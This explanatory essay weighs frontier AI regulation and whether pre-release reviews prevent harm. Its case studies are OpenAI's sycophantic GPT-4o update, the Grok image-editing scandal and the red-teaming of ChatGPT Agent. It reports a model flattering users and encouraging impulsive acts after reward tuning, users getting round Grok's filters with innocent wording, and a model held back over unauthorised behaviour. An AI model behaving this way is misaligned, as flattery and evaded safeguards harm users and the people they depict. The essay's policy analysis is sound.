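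Bronwyn Howell makes a different objection in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), that a focus on frontier developers neglects the industries that use their models. Howell argues that managing risk in those industries matters just as much and that developers can't do it alone. The medical chatbot example supports this view, because a health regulator would understand the insurer's plan better than an expert on AI weapons risk would. But a hospital regulator can't easily prevent a general-purpose model from helping somebody make a virus. Sector rules and frontier rules deal with different dangers, and the EU has both.

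The most bitter dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it must, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Yet the three frontier laws are deliberately similar. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so most developers will follow the laws everywhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this route to a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism". The patchwork argument is more convincing for the many other state laws on AI, which differ more.

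The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws by threatening to withhold federal funds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits these threats with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but they did not stop California, New York or Illinois. Supporters of safety rules disagree about which concessions to make. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the House draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. On the right, Representative Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

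The November elections may have made a compromise more likely. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but that the president, who prefers lighter regulation, could veto any bill. Londono expects this to favour modest rules. A federal law that required only publication and overrode state laws could leave developers with weaker checks than Illinois will impose from 2028, when its yearly audits begin.

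## Do reviews before release prevent harm?

Legislators wrote these laws because they believed that assessing a model before release makes harm less likely. Reviews have found dangers and changed products. But it is much harder to show that reviewed products cause less harm than similar products whose makers skipped the review, and the public data don't allow that comparison.

### Looking for harm that didn't happen

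When testers find a danger, this shows that they were looking in a useful place. The evidence that a review prevents harm is stronger if the company then repairs the fault, adds a safeguard or refuses to release the product, because companies ignore many of the recommendations they get. Even stronger evidence would be fewer injuries, crimes and other incidents than would have happened without the review.

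Nobody can observe what would have happened without a review. If a filter added after a review stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, there is no victim to count, and perhaps there would have been none without the filter either. Comparing products doesn't solve the problem, because a company tends to test longest the products it expects to cause the most trouble. Those products could still have the most incidents even if every review helped.

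The US review of thalidomide is a famous case of a review before release preventing harm. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States, where the company had handed out samples.

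We know what harm Kelsey prevented only because other countries had allowed thalidomide to be sold. Her first specific concern was nerve damage, so the delay protected American families from a danger she had not initially suspected, birth defects, which came to light after children elsewhere were harmed. AI developers often release a system in many countries at once, which leaves fewer unexposed people to compare with its users or to protect once a harm is discovered.

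### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI has described one failed review in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model whose safety testers had been short of time before its original launch in 2024. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

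The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

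The update then went through several checks:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

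The trial with users was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested whether users liked it, so a flattering model would tend to pass. Customers also come back to products they like, which gives a company competing for them a commercial reason to trust that measure. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention competitors or a deadline, so the case is not evidence that competitive pressure caused the mistake.

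The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not estimate how many of them had acted on bad advice.

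Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce even small updates. Its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over unauthorised behaviour, is at least consistent with the new rule on blocking launches. Another week of the original tests would probably not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy, and the people who did notice the problem needed more influence over the decision.

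### Grok and the "Edit Image" button

At the end of 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The most detailed official findings are in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026). X Corp. runs the social network X, where users could already ask Grok's account to edit pictures in public conversations. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to images on X, including those that other people had posted.

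Within days, users got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the number but concluded that such images were present on the companies' services.

X Corp. and xAI had both carried out privacy impact assessments. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but didn't add the newer one until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not its public account on X, which it considered just another way to reach the same service. This overlooked the fact that the account posted its images in public conversations by default, while images made in the separate Grok app stayed private unless the user shared a link.

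xAI's assessment did mention that someone might use realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of people might make them. Even rare misuse adds up on a service with millions of users.

So the companies had partly foreseen the harm but badly underestimated it. A few red-teamers could have tested the filters before launch, using photographs of consenting adults. The commissioner found that the companies had launched the feature without properly assessing its risks, and that stronger safeguards from the start could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost.

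Their response was also slow. The companies began investigating on 28 December, but xAI did not block such requests to the public account until 8 January, or to the other versions of Grok until 14 January. X Corp. later said that its measures had roughly halved violations by Grok, but did not say how many there had been.

The commissioner concluded that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, and recommended suspending the image tool until they could show the safeguards worked. The companies disputed the findings and declined to suspend it. They said they had never intended Grok to make such images, that users were primarily responsible for what they created, and that they were taking all reasonable steps. They added further safeguards, but the commissioner said they had not yet shown that these worked. The commissioner can't issue fines or binding orders and would have to go to court,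 according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

The European Commission is also investigating whether X produced the risk report that EU law requires before a platform adds features that critically affect its risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

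The EU case was still open at the start of December. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, alleging that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). Vergnolle blames the weak safeguards on a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. That may be right, but the Canadian findings concern what the companies failed to assess and don't establish why.

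### Dangers found in time

OpenAI's review of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and act for its user, is a good example of one that worked. Before the product launched in July 2025, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety made 110 attempts to defeat its safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 of these attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds and that engineers fixed the weaknesses before launch. Red teams also found seven "universal" exploits, which work for many different harmful requests. After the repairs, about 5% of attacks still succeeded in one test involving irrelevant instructions on web pages.

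A second success came in 2025, when several companies added safeguards after tests for biological weapons risk were inconclusive. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a larger change, since the test results affected who could use the model at all.

Government testers have also found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the companies had missed, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. But OpenAI describes its work with the British institute on biological safeguards as continuous and not tied to a particular launch, so some fixes may come only after a product's release.

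These cases are good evidence that testing changes products, but we can't learn from them how many attackers would have found the same weaknesses, or how many weaknesses the testers missed. Using two separate teams would help to estimate the number missed. Suppose one team finds 16 serious weaknesses and another finds 12, of which eight are also on the first team's list. The second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably finds about half of all serious weaknesses. Since it found 12, there are probably about 24 in total, of which the two teams together have found 20. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are hard for both teams to find, but it is more informative than a list of successes.

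### Why incident counts can't settle it

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely quoted figures on AI going wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is an increase of 55%, but it doesn't show that reviews got worse or that they failed. To measure safety, we would need something like

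$$\text{incidents per use} = \frac{\text{reported incidents}}{\text{number of uses} \times \text{share of incidents reported}}$$

If people reported the same share of incidents in 2025, the rate of incidents per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 24% if use grew by only a quarter. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, which by itself would increase the count.

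How researchers collect incidents matters even more. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in January 2026, more than the other database recorded in all of 2025. AI News explains that the OECD uses a broader, automated method. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts the OECD's recent average above 300 a month. Neither database's total reflects severity well, because one entry could cover a single bad answer or the millions of Grok images.

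A useful comparison would need the number of incidents per million uses for similar products, and a record of how each company had reviewed its product. California's planned summaries won't allow this comparison because they won't name companies.

### Drugs and aircraft

People who want stricter review often point to medicines and airliners, whose makers have to satisfy a regulator before selling them. The table gives the usual US rules for both, along with the regulatory position of a frontier model in the US.

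| | New drug | New airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Laboratory and animal studies, then controlled trials in people | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests against detailed standards | Tests chosen mostly by the developer |
| Who has to prove what | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use | The maker must show that the design meets the standards | The developer must publish its assessment under some state laws |
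| Approval before sale | FDA | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | None |
| Cost of delay | Patients wait for treatment; the maker loses sales under patent | Airlines keep older aircraft; the maker may lose orders | Users wait for benefits; the developer may lose customers to a rival |
| After sale | Reports of side effects, further studies, withdrawal | Accident investigations, compulsory repairs, grounding | Mainly the developer's own monitoring, with some compulsory incident reports |

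Trials of a drug usually take years, and the FDA then aims to decide on most applications in six to ten months. Patients can die waiting for a drug that might have helped them. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested that this was happening during FDA reviews, and the agency created faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. In some of these cases, it accepts less complete evidence on condition that the company does further studies after approval.

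Aviation engineers aim to limit failures that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone couldn't show this, because they would have to run for about three billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and add backups for the critical ones. Nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model, because its behaviour doesn't come from separate parts with known failure rates.

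Approval processes can also fail when companies compete. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification in 2017, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Congressional investigators blamed, among other things, pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and the FAA's practice of delegating much of the checking to Boeing staff. An AI regulator that relied on developers' employees could have the same problem.

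Drugs and aircraft are also easier to review because they have limited purposes. The FDA can check whether a pill lowers blood pressure in a defined group of patients, but people may use a general-purpose model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and attack computers. Unlike a disease, people who want to misuse the model will deliberately change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Nobody can run a controlled trial to measure how often a model contributes to a pandemic.

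OpenAI could not keep up its pace of a launch or update every 19 days if each one needed several years of trials, as a new drug does. A patent stops other companies from selling a drug maker's molecule during those trials, whereas an AI developer has little to stop a competitor from offering a similar model first. However, a developer can correct a model on its own servers within a day, while a doctor can't remove a drug that a patient has already absorbed.

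The comparison works better for an AI product with one purpose. Researchers could randomly assign 20,000 patients to the medical chatbot or the existing telephone line and compare how many suffer serious injuries. A health regulator would learn a great deal about the chatbot from that trial, but almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

### The case against longer reviews

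Delaying a release can cause injuries as well as prevent them. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 60 serious injuries a year by sending people to hospital sooner, but causes 10 a year without safeguards. The company could release it now and add the safeguards in three months, or wait until they are ready. Over those three months, the early release would prevent 15 serious injuries and cause 2.5. Waiting would therefore result in 12.5 more serious injuries, on average.

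This changes if an early release could cause a disaster that the company can't undo. Let $b$ be the injuries that the product prevents each year, $h$ those it causes, and $t$ the delay in years. If the delay would remove a probability $p$ of a disaster injuring $D$ people, waiting is better when

$$pD > t(b-h)$$

For the chatbot, the right-hand side is 12.5. A one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster injuring 100,000 people makes the left-hand side 100, so waiting is clearly better. The calculation depends on the delay removing the danger and on knowing $p$, the number assessors find hardest to estimate. A company that spends three months repeating tests the model has already passed gets the downside of waiting and very little of the benefit.

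Long reviews also favour large firms. A $10 million review costs 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $50 million. The large company can also cover its expenses with income from existing products while it waits. Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but the models they release may be just as dangerous. Public testing facilities could lower the cost for everyone if governments paid for enough of them.

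Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose people to serious harm. Some problems become visible only when millions of people use a product in ways its makers did not expect. OpenAI makes this argument about changes in tone and style, and says it had not focused on people seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT.

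But the sycophantic update is a poor argument for skipping reviews, because some testers had sensed the problem before launch. It also didn't take millions of users to foresee that people would misuse a tool for editing photographs of strangers. These failures are a better argument for wider tests and more attention to warnings, which may take days, than for a long waiting period for every model.

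### Watching the product after release

Drug regulators keep reviewing drugs after approving them, because trials with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000, and some dangers take years to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

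AI developers can do something similar with a staged release, which works better when the fault is common. Without its safeguards, the medical chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations. If a tenth of its expected users get it first, they will hold about 100,000 conversations in a year and receive a dangerous answer roughly once every five weeks. Someone also has to recognise the answer as dangerous. Sycophancy, by contrast, affected ordinary conversations and became obvious within days.

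Monitoring reduces harm only if the company acts on what it finds. OpenAI started limiting the sycophantic update within three days of completing the rollout, while xAI blocked sexualised edits by Grok's public account 11 days after it started investigating. Before launch, a company can decide what it will measure, what result will trigger a withdrawal, and which employee can order one at night or on a weekend.

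Monitoring after release can't replace a review before release when the first failure is irreversible. A company can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing an image tool doesn't delete the copies of a picture that strangers have saved.

Early users also bear some of the risk, often without knowing they are part of a test. OpenAI's proposed trial with volunteers is fairer in this respect, but volunteers may be more confident with technology than the people who most need protection. The women and children in the Grok pictures could not have volunteered, since many had never used the product.
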